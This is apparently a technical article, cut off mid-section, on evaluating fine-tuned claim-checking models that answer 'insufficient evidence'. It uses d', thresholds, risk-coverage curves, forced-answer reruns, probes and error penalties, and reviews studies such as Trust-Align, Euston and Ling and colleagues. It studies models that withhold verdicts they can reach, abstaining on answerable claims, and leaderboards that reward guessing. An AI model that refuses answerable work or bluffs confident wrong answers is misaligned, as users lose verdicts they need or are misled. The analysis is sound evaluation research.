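The conclusion depends on how many correct verdicts the cut-off leaves. Dropping 46 verdicts at random would leave about 149 correct on average, and a perfect ranking would keep all 180. If the cut-off left only 155, the fine-tuned model would have 19 more correct verdicts at the same coverage, a gain this ranking couldn't provide. If the cut-off left 178, it would have done better than fine-tuning. Both sets of results cover the same claims, so the evaluator can build a transition table and run McNemar's test.

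The evaluator should apply the same cut-off to the 100 unanswerable claims. If the original model then abstains on about 64 of them, the cut-off reproduces both parts of the shift. Choosing the cut-off to match coverage doesn't use the correct answers, so it gives the original model no unfair advantage. A cut-off meant for actual use should still be chosen on a separate set of claims.

Comparing the models at only one level of coverage can be misleading if the fine-tuned model happens to do well only there. A risk-coverage curve extends the comparison to every cut-off. Thakur and colleagues describe it as a plot of the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered. The original model's curve would pass through 33.3% risk at 90% coverage and 22.8% at 74.7%. The fine-tuned model's risk at 74.7% coverage is 22.3%, which is practically on that curve. Ranking the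 fine-tuned model's own verdicts gives a second curve, which should lie below the original's if the fine-tuned model is more accurate across the range. The curves may cross, so it's best to decide which levels of coverage matter before comparing them.

If the confidence scores give a poor ranking, the comparison makes the original model look worse than it is and fine-tuning look better. In Cacioli's tests, correct answers taken from a reference list often had lower probabilities than the models' own wrong answers, partly because the reference answers weren't in the models' own wording. Fixed labels mostly avoid this problem, since the evaluator only needs to compare the probabilities of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient evidence". But if a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning may already determine the verdict, and the label's probability may then be close to 1 on almost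 every claim.

If token probabilities are missing or uninformative, the evaluator can run the original model ten times on each claim with random sampling and use the share of runs that agree with its main verdict as the score. Only a few scores are possible, so there will be ties. Suppose all ten runs agree on 200 claims and nine of ten agree on another 40. To reach 224 claims, the evaluator needs 24 of those 40, and should count 24/40 of the correct verdicts among them rather than choose which 24 to include.

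Asking the model for a percentage takes less work, but Cacioli cites work by Steyvers and colleagues which found that token likelihoods separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Increasingly cautious prompts can also provide a rough curve, but they may do more than move the threshold. In Cacioli's study, a cautious prompt lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25 and barely moved c. Whichever score the evaluator uses, they should report its AUC for separating the original model's right and wrong verdicts beside the result, since a value near 0.5 would make the comparison meaningless.

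### Moving the threshold on purpose

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately used training to move a threshold while leaving sensitivity almost unchanged. Their test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is wise in a given situation. For example, a humidifier suits a very dry room but not a dangerously wet one, so a model has to understand the situation as well as know what the tool does.

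A rule calculates each answer. Let *v* be the state of the room, with 0 as the goal, and let the tool change it by *m*. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the room to the goal:

ΔU = |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|

A humidifier that adds 2 to a room at −2 scores +2, so the answer is "Yes". In a room at +3, it scores −2 and the answer is "No". Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's answers:

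P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(ΔU − τ)))

The slope *a* measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the model is equally likely to output "Yes" or "No". A positive τ means that the model's threshold for acting is too high.

Dong and colleagues first moved the threshold by steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations. On When2Call, a separate test of when to call a software tool, steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered its c for acting from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by 3 points. For each model, they chose the steering strength from those that kept d' within 25% of its starting value, so the steering results alone can't show that steering naturally leaves sensitivity unchanged. Eleven of the sixteen models moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed both control tests.

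The evidence from training is better. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate their own steered copies on half the questions, then tested them on the other half without steering. In a separate experiment, they trained the same four models on the correct answers. Each cell below gives *a*, τ and accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Trained on steered copy | Trained on correct answers |
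|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33, 60% | 0.55, −2.11, 64% | 1.09, −0.02, 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88, 65% | 0.73, +0.86, 70% | 1.22, +0.18, 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36, +2.17, 59% | 0.35, +0.30, 61% | 1.56, −0.41, 83% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59, +3.47, 59% | 0.42, +0.19, 62% | 1.16, +0.08, 79% |

Imitating the steered copy moved τ in every model without a significant change in *a*. The change in *a* was small enough to count as equivalent to zero in Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but the results were inconclusive for the other two models. On five outside benchmarks, AUC changed by at most 0.02. Accuracy on FLIPACT still rose by one to five points because all four models had been too reluctant to act. On outside benchmarks where a model started out too ready to act, the same shift usually lowered accuracy. Higher accuracy can therefore come from a threshold that suits the test better.

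Training on correct answers raised *a* in every model and also brought τ close to zero, so sensitivity and threshold can move together. But the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to the outside benchmarks, where d' rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels produced changes of similar size. An evaluator who finds a higher d' on claims from the training source should test claims from elsewhere before concluding that the model's judgement has improved in general.

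Dong and colleagues also found that part of the apparent threshold was a preference for a particular word. When they reversed questions, such as by asking whether using the tool was a mistake, most of the shift on FLIPACT changed sign because the trained models still favoured "Yes". Some of the shift remained on two benchmarks without "Yes" or "No" answers. A claim checker could likewise come to favour the words "insufficient evidence". Asking it "Does the evidence settle this claim?" and, separately, "Does the evidence leave this claim open?" would help detect this.

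Their results also cast some doubt on the idea of a smooth evidence scale. The models' "Yes" rates jumped between −1 and 0 and were flat on either side, so the models said "Yes" no more often to a tool that helped a lot than to one that helped a little. A model's threshold on FLIPACT also didn't predict its threshold on When2Call. Both findings are reasons to measure d' and c on the task the model will do.

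### Models trained to abstain

The three abstention-tuned models in the *Minecraft* test moved along the trade-off that other models already showed. Thakur and colleagues report that two of them, the 3B and 7B versions of Trust-Align, were less than half as accurate on answerable questions as their baselines. The 3B model scored 22.7%, against 49.1% for its baseline, and the 7B model scored 24.5%, against 57.9%. These scores give half marks for partly correct answers and none for abstentions.

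The baseline models' scores on the same questions show how well the tuned models chose what to withhold. The third column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Tuned model | Baseline's score on withheld questions | Baseline's score on attempted questions | Tuned model's score on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B (withheld 395 of 700) | 43.2% | 57% | 52.2% |
| Trust-Align 7B (withheld 401 of 700) | 52.4% | 65% | 57.4% |

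The questions both models declined to answer were somewhat harder than the rest, but their baselines had scored 43% and 52% on them. On the questions they did answer, both models did worse than their baselines. The comparison is slightly unfair because their developers trained them to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer, while this test also accepts answers from memory.

An apparent change in d' can depend heavily on the assumption of equal spread. With abstention as the response, Trust-Align 3B's d' appears to fall from about 1.6 to 1.1. But if the slope were 0.75, rather than the 1 that equal spread implies, both results would lie on the same curve and sensitivity would be unchanged. When a threshold moves this far, the evaluator needs to know the slope before saying whether judgement got better or worse.

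Abstain-R1 looks better when its baseline uses the same prompt template.

| With the Abstain-R1 template | Correct abstentions | Answerable questions attempted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 75.7% | 75.9% | 1.40 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 1.78 |

Training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by less than 3, which looks like a real gain in sensitivity. The slope matters little because the attempt rate changed so little. This gain is consistent with the finding that Abstain-R1 stayed on the existing trade-off, because other, often much larger, models set that trade-off, and a small model can improve on its own baseline without beating the best of them.

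### Taking apart a 34-point gain

*Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) shows how unreadable verdicts, better judgement and a changed threshold can combine in one headline figure. It describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to label mathematical statements true or false. Two of the three researchers work for FLock.io, the company that publishes the model. They took statements from research papers, made a corrupted copy of each, and trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. The test had 200 true and 200 false statements. Some of the figures below are calculated from those in *Euston*.

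| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 29.5% | 63.75% |
| No readable verdict | 38.0% | 0.25% |
| Correct, among readable verdicts | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| False statements labelled "false" | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| True statements labelled "false" | 38.5% | 51.5% |

The original model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and the test counted those replies as wrong. Cheng and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 34 points to more readable verdicts and 16 to better judgement, but that split depends on the order of calculation. Accuracy over all items is coverage (the share of items with a readable verdict) times accuracy on the covered items. If the gain in accuracy on covered items is calculated first, at the original model's coverage of 62%, judgement accounts for only 10 points and readability for 24. A range of 10 to 16 points therefore describes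 the gain from judgement better than either number alone.

On an outside benchmark containing only false statements, the model's score rose much more, from 40.37% to 86.89%. Cheng and colleagues say they don't take this rise at face value, because a model that always answered "false" would score 100%. On the balanced test, the trained model also labelled more of the true statements "false" than before, rejecting over half of them.

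Most of the apparent threshold shift comes from the model finishing its answers. With "false" as the response and every unreadable reply counted as a decision not to say "false", d' rises from −0.01 to 0.77 and c falls from 0.30 to −0.42, which suggests better discrimination and a much greater readiness to reject. Among readable verdicts alone, d' rises from −0.15 to 0.78, but c falls only from −0.30 to −0.43, a change that could be chance. The share of true statements rejected falls from 64.7% to 51.5%. However, the statements the model originally finished may not be typical of all 400.

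Cheng and colleagues measure discrimination by the gap between the last two rows of the table, which grew from −0.5 to 27.5 points. They call this gap "immune to any constant shift in skepticism". That is true if the shift adds the same number of percentage points to both rates, but a change of threshold usually changes them by different amounts. With d' fixed at 0.77, the gap would be 30 points at a c of 0, 19 at a c of 1 and 4 at a c of 2. In the worked example, the corresponding gap grows from 30 to 38.7 points although d' stays the same. The improvement in Euston is still real, because the original model had a d' of about zero, and changing the threshold can't create a gap when d' is zero.

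They also report that when the trained model gave different verdicts to a statement and its corrupted copy, it was right 84.1% of the time, and they take this as a sign that it can recognise when it knows. But given its two rejection rates, the model would have been right in about 78% of such pairs even if it had judged each statement independently, and with only 82 pairs the difference could be chance. Ranking its verdicts by confidence would test the idea more directly.

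The result comes from one training run, which Cheng and colleagues chose to report after seeing the evaluation. They also note that the balanced test provides little evidence of how well the model would screen real papers. If 1% of statements were false, only about 1.5% of the model's "false" labels would be correct.

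## Testing whether the model still has the answers it withholds

When a fine-tuned model returns "insufficient evidence" on an answerable claim, it may have lost the ability to find the right verdict, or it may still be able to find the verdict but withhold it. The original model's results can't distinguish these cases because they only show what the model could answer before tuning. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, for example, the baselines of the two Trust-Align models scored 43% and 52% on the questions the tuned models declined to answer. A more direct test is to make the tuned models answer again without the option to abstain.

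### The forced-answer rerun

The evaluator removes "insufficient evidence" from the permitted labels, along with every instruction that refers to it, and runs both models again on the 300 answerable claims. Each claim gets a fresh conversation, and the evidence and settings stay the same. Suppose both models repeat their definite verdicts, the original model gets 16 of the 30 claims on which it had withheld a verdict right, and the fine-tuned model gets 22 of its 76 right.

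| 300 answerable claims | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when abstention is allowed | 180 | 174 |
| Withheld | 30 | 76 |
| Withheld claims right when forced | 16 (53%) | 22 (29%) |
| Total right when forced | 196 (65.3%) | 196 (65.3%) |

With abstention allowed, the fine-tuned model gave six fewer correct verdicts, but it also withheld six more right answers. Without abstention the totals are equal, so fine-tuning hasn't made the model better at choosing between "supported" and "refuted". If the fine-tuned model had got 40 of its 76 withheld claims right, its total would have been 214, a gain of 6 points. If it had got only 10 right, its total would have been 184, and the model would have lost answers it had before training. Equal totals don't prove that nothing changed, though. If exactly one of the two models was right on 40 of the claims, the 95% range for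 the difference would be about ±4 points.

The rerun compares the models at full coverage, so it doesn't require confidence scores. It doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model got better at choosing which claims to withhold, or at recognising unanswerable ones. Testing those abilities still requires the equal-coverage comparison and d'.

The fine-tuned model got 22 of the 76 claims right (29%), significantly fewer than the 38 expected by chance (p < 0.001). The score is this low because the claims are not a random sample. The original model had got 40 of them wrong and 15 right, and had withheld its answer on the other 21. If the fine-tuned model fell back on the original's answers, and about half of the withheld ones were right, it would get about 26 right in total. Missing evidence alone would give a score near 50%, so the lower score suggests that something in these claims leads the model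 to the wrong verdict, such as a passage that repeats the claim's figure but refers to another year.

Chance is therefore a poor baseline for low scores, and the original model's answers on the same claims are a better one. A score well above 50% is easier to interpret, because it means the model was withholding answers it could often get right.

The evaluator should rerun all 300 claims, not just those on which a model withheld its verdict, because a new list of labels can also change verdicts the models had already given. Some models may answer "insufficient evidence" even when the prompt doesn't offer that label. The evaluator should count these replies separately, since a model trained heavily to abstain could produce many of them and look as if it had lost the answers.

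### How much an "Unknown" option changes

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) forced answers in this way after measuring the effect of offering the option itself. The October 2026 version covers three commercial models and 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of facts and a conclusion that the facts prove or disprove. Half the problems came from FLD, a computer-generated collection, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote. The models answered once with "True" and "False" as the only options and once with a third option for undetermined conclusions.

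| Model and problem set | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

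Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models answered "Unknown" to 34.5% of problems that had a definite answer. Going by these averages, accuracy when the models committed to an answer rose from about 79% to 91%. Changing the prompt, without any training, produced the same pattern as in the worked example. The exact figures may not apply to the public versions of these models, because Ling and colleagues used copies on a partner company's servers and say these performed very differently from the public ones.

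The models chose "Unknown" selectively. On 600 further problems where it was the right answer, they chose it 85.1% of the time. Their choices were also fairly stable. When Ling and colleagues asked a model three more times about each problem it had abstained on, it abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. Moving the option to another place in the list changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points.

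Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", worked almost as well, changing the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers the abstentions, whatever the option means, but their prompts weaken this claim. The instruction still asked whether each conclusion was true, false or undetermined ("uncertain" for FOLIO). Only the label changed, so a model could work out what "Cerulean" stood for, and one reply called it "a placeholder for uncertainty". The experiment therefore doesn't show that a truly meaningless option would attract answers.

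Adding "Unknown" to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The instruction stayed the same in this test, and exam questions normally have their answer among the options, whereas "undetermined" is an ordinary result in logic problems. It is also an ordinary result in claim checking, which is therefore probably more prone to this loss of accuracy than exam questions are.

### Forced answers and guessing

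Ling and colleagues then had the models reconsider the problems on which they had withheld an answer, this time allowing only "True" or "False". The models got about 66% right overall, and between 52.5% and 83.4% depending on the model and problem set. The lowest figure, for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, was indistinguishable from guessing.

Some of the right answers must be lucky. To allow for this, Ling and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer, and is then always right, or tosses a coin. If it knows a share *k* of the withheld answers,

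forced accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

so *k* = 2 × forced accuracy − 1, or about 32% overall. They call this a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions where the model had the answer. But a model that leaned only slightly towards the right side on every problem could also score 66% without knowing any of the answers for certain. In the worked example, the formula gives 7% for the original model and −42% for the fine-tuned one, which is impossible. It fails because the fine-tuned model's forced answers lean towards the wrong verdict instead of splitting evenly. Reporting the forced accuracy itself is safer.

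Examiners face the same problem with people. *The progress test of medicine* describes a Dutch exam in which students can choose a question mark when they don't know an answer. When the examiners also asked students for their best guess, the percentage of correct answers was higher. The examiners took this as a sign of partial knowledge, although pure guessing would also have raised the percentage. According to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, students who dislike risk tend to choose the question mark even when they have partial knowledge. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option* describes how a "don't know" option in questionnaires about autism can hide partial knowledge, while leaving it out can inflate scores through guessing.

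The models in the study by Ling and colleagues also got a second attempt and a strong hint that a definite answer existed. The rerun continued the original conversation, with a message telling the model to pay more attention and that the problem could be reasoned out. The drop in accuracy allows a rough check. If the answers to the other problems changed equally in both directions, the models had been right on about 57% of the withheld problems when they first saw them without "Unknown" (19.8 of 34.5 points). Some of the 66% may therefore come from the second attempt, so a fresh conversation with neutral wording is better.

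Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had abstained because the question was objectively unanswerable or because it was too difficult. The models chose the first explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and problem set. Ling and colleagues call this an introspective gap, since the models could often answer when forced. The evidence for such a gap is weak, because the models had only two options and "Unknown" already meant that the facts didn't settle the conclusion. They may have been repeating their earlier answer. But the result does show that an evaluator can't rely on a model's explanation instead of running the test.

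### What the written reasoning shows

Removing an option can change how a model works on a problem as well as which label it chooses. In one FLD problem, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether "Kendra is presidential". Without "Unknown" as an option, it chained five facts and correctly answered "True". With "Unknown" available, it missed the chain and answered that the facts didn't settle the matter. A forced answer therefore shows what the model can do when it has to decide, but the model may not have reached that answer when it abstained.

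Ling and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the model reaches the right answer and then overrides it at the end. To test this, they inferred a verdict from each model's written reasoning, using a small language model that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. Adding "Unknown" raised the error rate of these inferred verdicts only from 34.4% to 37.0%, while the models' own accuracy fell by about 20 points.

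That comparison covers all the problems. On the withheld ones, the inferred verdict was right 40.6% of the time and the opposite of the right answer 37.4% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the reasoning alone doesn't establish that the model had the answer. One of their examples is also doubtful. The model had to judge the conclusion that a man called Jack is an iPhone, which the facts disprove. Its reasoning showed only that the conclusion didn't follow from the facts, yet they count it as having reached "False". The "Unknown" label exists to separate claims that merely don't follow from claims that the facts refute.

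If the software reports label probabilities, the evaluator can keep the original prompt and check whether "supported" or "refuted" was more probable. This avoids changing the task, so it comes closer to showing which verdict the model favoured when it abstained. Like the confidence scores used to compare models at equal coverage, this method works best for models that give a label without writing out their reasoning first.

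### Where "Unknown" enters, and the abstention tax

Ling and colleagues also examined the internal states of Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions trained in different ways. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The researchers used the logit lens, a technique that converts the internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When "Unknown" was an answer option, the log-odds of "Unknown" against the two definite answers rose sharply in the last eight of the 33 layers. The average rise over those eight layers was 13.9 in the version fine-tuned on example responses, 4.7 in the base model and 0.63 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone.

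Some increase is expected, because the prompt told the model when to choose "Unknown". The differences between versions are more informative and suggest that training on example responses strengthens the effect. But Ling and colleagues didn't look for "true" or "false" in the middle layers, so their claim that the right answer is still present there is an inference from the forced reruns, which used other models.

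They also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 in four sizes. In the two smallest sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and the share of answerable problems that the model withheld. They express this trade-off as an "abstention tax":

tax = rise in abstention on answerable items / rise in accuracy

On FLD, the tax was between 0.8 and 1.5 in these two sizes, so each point of accuracy gained came with roughly one extra point of wrongful abstention. In the two largest sizes, the gap in abstention mostly closed and the tax fell towards zero. Ling and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards abstaining on hard and unanswerable questions alike, so the model can't learn the difference. This is plausible, but they didn't examine or vary Gemma's training data.

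The tax is awkward for judging a single fine-tuned model. In the worked example, abstention on answerable claims rises by 15.3 points while forced accuracy doesn't rise, so the tax, which is the ratio of these two changes, is undefined. Reporting the two changes separately avoids this problem and also shows whether a small tax comes from little extra abstention or a large gain in accuracy.

### Information that the answer doesn't reflect

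A forced answer can also miss information that the model has. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal states. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions to check, half of them valid. The model answered "YES" to every one, but a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, so a forced-answer test would have seriously underestimated the model.

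Most of that information was available without a probe. The gap between the model's probabilities for "YES" and "NO" gave an AUC of 0.887, and moving a single cut-off, fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the probabilities shrank to 0.008. That model scored 84.8% when it wrote freely, partly because 113 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO", and 94.3% when it was restricted to those two words. Rerunning a model with this restriction can therefore recover answers lost to bad formatting, and an evaluator shouldn't count these as answers the model withheld out of caution.

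A misplaced cut-off can't explain the reversed rankings that Laubrock found. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model. Yet the base version of Apertus 1.5, an open 8-billion-parameter model, tended to rank false statements above true ones in its answers (d' = −0.88). After training on example responses, the model's answers ranked every pair of statements correctly. A forced rerun would probably have shown a large gain in accuracy, even though the base model already had the information.

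To find where the change took place, Laubrock copied internal states from the trained Apertus into the base model, halfway through the network. Copying the states for the words after the statement, where the model computes its answer, fully repaired the base model's answers. Copying the states for the statement itself had no effect at that depth. In another model, OLMo 2, copying the statement's states at a slightly earlier layer produced up to 82% of the improvement. Training can therefore change both how a model encodes a claim and how it turns that encoding into an answer.

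In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news articles written by people or by AI. The table gives d' for the models' answers about whether a person or an AI wrote other German texts.

| Test texts | Conversations only | With labelled news |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
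| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

Probes still detected authorship in the chat messages about as well as before, but the model's answers got worse. The features that mark AI-written news indicated the wrong author in chats, and the model's answers still followed them. A claim checker fine-tuned on one kind of claim could fail in the same way on another. The evaluator should therefore run the forced test on claims from both the training source and other sources, and shouldn't take a lower score as proof that the model has lost information.

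A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has the answer in any useful sense. For the chat messages, a classifier that only counted words reached a d' of 1.73, while the typical probe reached 1.35, so a probe may merely detect features of the text that the model never combines into a judgement. Villuri and colleagues found that a probe still scored 0.817 when the model was given only the conclusion and none of the premises, against 0.962 with both. The model also may not use the information a probe finds. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe for errors worked almost equally well with extended reasoning on or off, yet turning reasoning on cut the model's accuracy from 29.1% to 12.8% on problems without inserted errors. If an evaluator trains a probe on a claim checker, it has to outperform both the same kind of classifier trained on the words of the claim and evidence and the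 model's own label probabilities.

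## Deciding whether fewer errors are worth more abstentions

On the answerable claims in the worked example, fine-tuning removed 40 wrong verdicts but also removed 6 correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does, which no test of the model can measure, so two people who agree on every count in the transition table can still choose different models.

### Two views of an abstention

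One argument for calling the change a gain is that abstentions mislead readers less than errors do. A wrong verdict looks like a right one, so readers have no reason to check it, whereas "insufficient evidence" gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing. On this view, even if the model has learned nothing, turning 40 errors into abstentions protects people from 40 false beliefs.

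The argument against accepting more abstentions in exchange for fewer errors is that the model decides no more claims correctly than before, and a model could avoid all errors by always abstaining. People use a claim checker to get verdicts, and each abstention leaves them to check the claim themselves. On an answerable claim, "insufficient evidence" is also a false statement about the evidence, and a reader may take it as a reason to doubt something true. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of fact checks written by a language model, in which an "unsure" answer did not have a neutral effect on readers.

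Both arguments are sound, and they differ mostly over how much harm an error does and what happens to a claim after the model abstains. A score can include both factors.

### Putting a price on errors

The simplest rule gives 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong verdict:

score = correct − λ × wrong

On the 300 answerable claims, the original model scores 180 − 90λ and the fine-tuned model scores 174 − 50λ. The scores are equal at λ = 6/40 = 0.15, and the fine-tuned model scores higher at any larger penalty.

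The penalty also determines how confident a model should be before it commits. If a verdict has probability *p* of being right, committing earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average and abstaining earns 0. Committing therefore pays when *p* is above a confidence target *t*, where

λ = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A user who wants a verdict only if it is at least 75% likely to be right should set λ to 3.

| Penalty λ | Confidence target *t* | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
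|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 180 | 174 |
| 0.15 | 13% | 166.5 | 166.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 90 | 124 |
| 3 | 75% | −90 | 24 |
| 9 | 90% | −630 | −276 |

A model that abstained on all 300 claims would score 0. The original model scores above 0 only when λ is below 2, and the fine-tuned model only when λ is below 3.48. Those penalties correspond to targets of 66.7% and 77.7%, which are the two models' accuracies on the claims where they don't abstain. For a user who needs 90% confidence, the fine-tuned model is better than the original, but neither is accurate enough.

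Money makes the break-even point easier to judge. Suppose a correct verdict saves a newsroom £20 of a fact-checker's time. The original model is then the better choice only if an error costs less than £3, which is unlikely if errors reach publication. But abstentions may cost something too, because someone has to read the reply before starting again. If each abstention costs a fraction *a* of what a correct verdict is worth, the fine-tuned model is ahead when

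λ > 0.15 + 1.15*a*

At £5 per abstention, *a* is 0.25 and the break-even cost of an error rises to £8.75.

With only 300 claims, the break-even point is also uncertain. If abstentions carry no penalty, the fine-tuned model's lead exceeds the 95% margin of error only when λ is above about 0.54. At λ = 1, it leads by 34 points, with a range of roughly 13 to 55.

A high error penalty λ justifies the abstentions but not the fine-tuning, because the original model with a confidence cut-off would score almost the same as the fine-tuned model (173 − 51λ in the equal-coverage comparison). When λ is below 0.41, requiring a verdict on every claim is better. Both models got 196 claims right and 104 wrong in the forced-answer rerun, which gives a score of 196 − 104λ, higher than the fine-tuned model's score with abstention.

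### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Ranking models by accuracy over all items sets λ to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which presents research by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that this practice encourages models to make things up. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses ranks above one that abstains. Because most leaderboards use accuracy, developers have a reason to build models that guess.

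The results of two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, illustrate the problem. The last row below is calculated from the published figures.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy when committed | 24% | 46% |

The older model is 2 percentage points more accurate, although it makes almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer adds 1 to the score and each error subtracts λ, the newer model scores higher once λ exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. Few users would consider an error that harmless. If an error cancels out a correct answer (λ = 1), the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4, so both do worse than a model that declined every question, which would score 0.

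The comparison is between two different models, not one model before and after tuning, so it doesn't isolate willingness to answer. It also doesn't show which model knows more. If the newer model had to answer every question, it would match the older model's accuracy by getting just 2 of every 52 declined questions right.

OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than abstentions and giving partial credit for appropriately expressing doubt. It wants the main evaluations to change because a separate test for invented answers has little influence beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing. The arithmetic behind this argument is hard to dispute, but the claim that leaderboards cause models to guess needs more evidence. OpenAI's article supports that claim with reasoning about incentives, not an experiment. The best support comes from training experiments by Shi and colleagues, in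 which rewarding only right answers made models decline to answer far less often.

### Objections to a penalty

A lawyer checking an advertisement and a reader curious about a rumour need different values of λ, and whoever picks the value can determine which model scores higher. Reporting the break-even point avoids this choice, because readers can compare it with the value that suits their own use. Putting the scoring rule in the prompt also helps, because otherwise a model can lose points for not following a rule it never received. For example, the evaluator can tell both models to give a verdict only if they are more than 75% confident, because a wrong verdict loses 3 points, a correct one earns 1 and an abstention on an answerable claim earns 0.

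Running the test with targets of 50%, 75% and 90% then shows whether the model can adjust. A model that follows the instruction will commit on fewer claims as the target rises, and will be right on at least that percentage of them. If the fine-tuned model commits on the same 224 claims each time, training has given it a fixed level of caution that suits some users but can't be adjusted for others.

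Another objection is that a penalty rewards models for abstaining. It does when λ is high enough, but in that case abstaining is better than using the model. The results should therefore include the score of a model that always abstains. Without it, a reader who sees −276 against −630 might conclude that the fine-tuned model is good enough.

A harder objection to answer is that some errors do more harm than others. A newsroom may suffer little if the checker rejects a true claim but a lot if it approves a false one. If all 40 avoided errors were cases where the original model called a true claim "refuted", this newsroom would gain very little from fine-tuning. The evaluator can set a separate penalty for each kind of error, but must then estimate two penalties instead of one.

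### How the mix of claims changes the answer

So far the scores have covered only answerable claims. On unanswerable ones, fine-tuning raised the share of correct verdicts from 40% to 64%. If a share *u* of all claims is unanswerable, the change in three-way accuracy (the share of correct verdicts when all three labels count) is

−0.02 × (1 − *u*) + 0.24 × *u*

This is positive only if *u* is above 0.02/0.26, or about 7.7%. With 300 answerable claims, 25 unanswerable ones are enough to cancel the loss of 6 correct verdicts. The 7.7% threshold is uncertain, though. If the true loss on answerable claims were 5.8 points, the largest loss in its 95% range, almost 20% of claims would have to be unanswerable, and if accuracy on answerable claims had risen, no unanswerable claims would be needed.

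With a penalty, the average change in score per claim becomes

(1 − *u*)(−0.02 + 0.133λ) + *u*(0.24 + 0.24λ)

The last term contains λ because each extra "insufficient evidence" verdict on an unanswerable claim replaces a wrong definite one. At λ = 0.1, fine-tuning raises the score even if as few as 2.5% of claims are unanswerable. On the worked example's full set of 400 claims, where *u* is 25%, the score is 220 − 150λ before fine-tuning and 238 − 86λ after, so fine-tuning raises it at every penalty.

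The mix of answerable and unanswerable claims also affects the comparison with a model that always answers "insufficient evidence". On the full set, that model earns 100 points for the unanswerable claims, and the fine-tuned model beats it only when λ is below 1.6, compared with 3.48 on the answerable claims alone. The link between λ and the confidence target also does not hold on the full set, because abstaining is no longer worth exactly zero.

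In the formula, *u* should be the share of unanswerable claims in actual use, which a test set rarely matches. An evaluator can estimate it by having people label a few hundred claims that users have submitted. If *u* is unknown, the evaluator should keep the results for answerable and unanswerable claims separate.

### A more reluctant checker that lost overall

The fixed-evidence study by Pavlíček and colleagues shows how often a reluctant model can abstain when the evidence is sufficient. Only 45 of the 300 claims truly lacked enough information, but the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 returned "not enough information" on 93 claims and the 27-billion version on 151. The models in the study differ in size and maker, not in fine-tuning.

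The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts. A wrong definite verdict scores −λ, and an unjustified "not enough information" or an unreadable reply scores 0.

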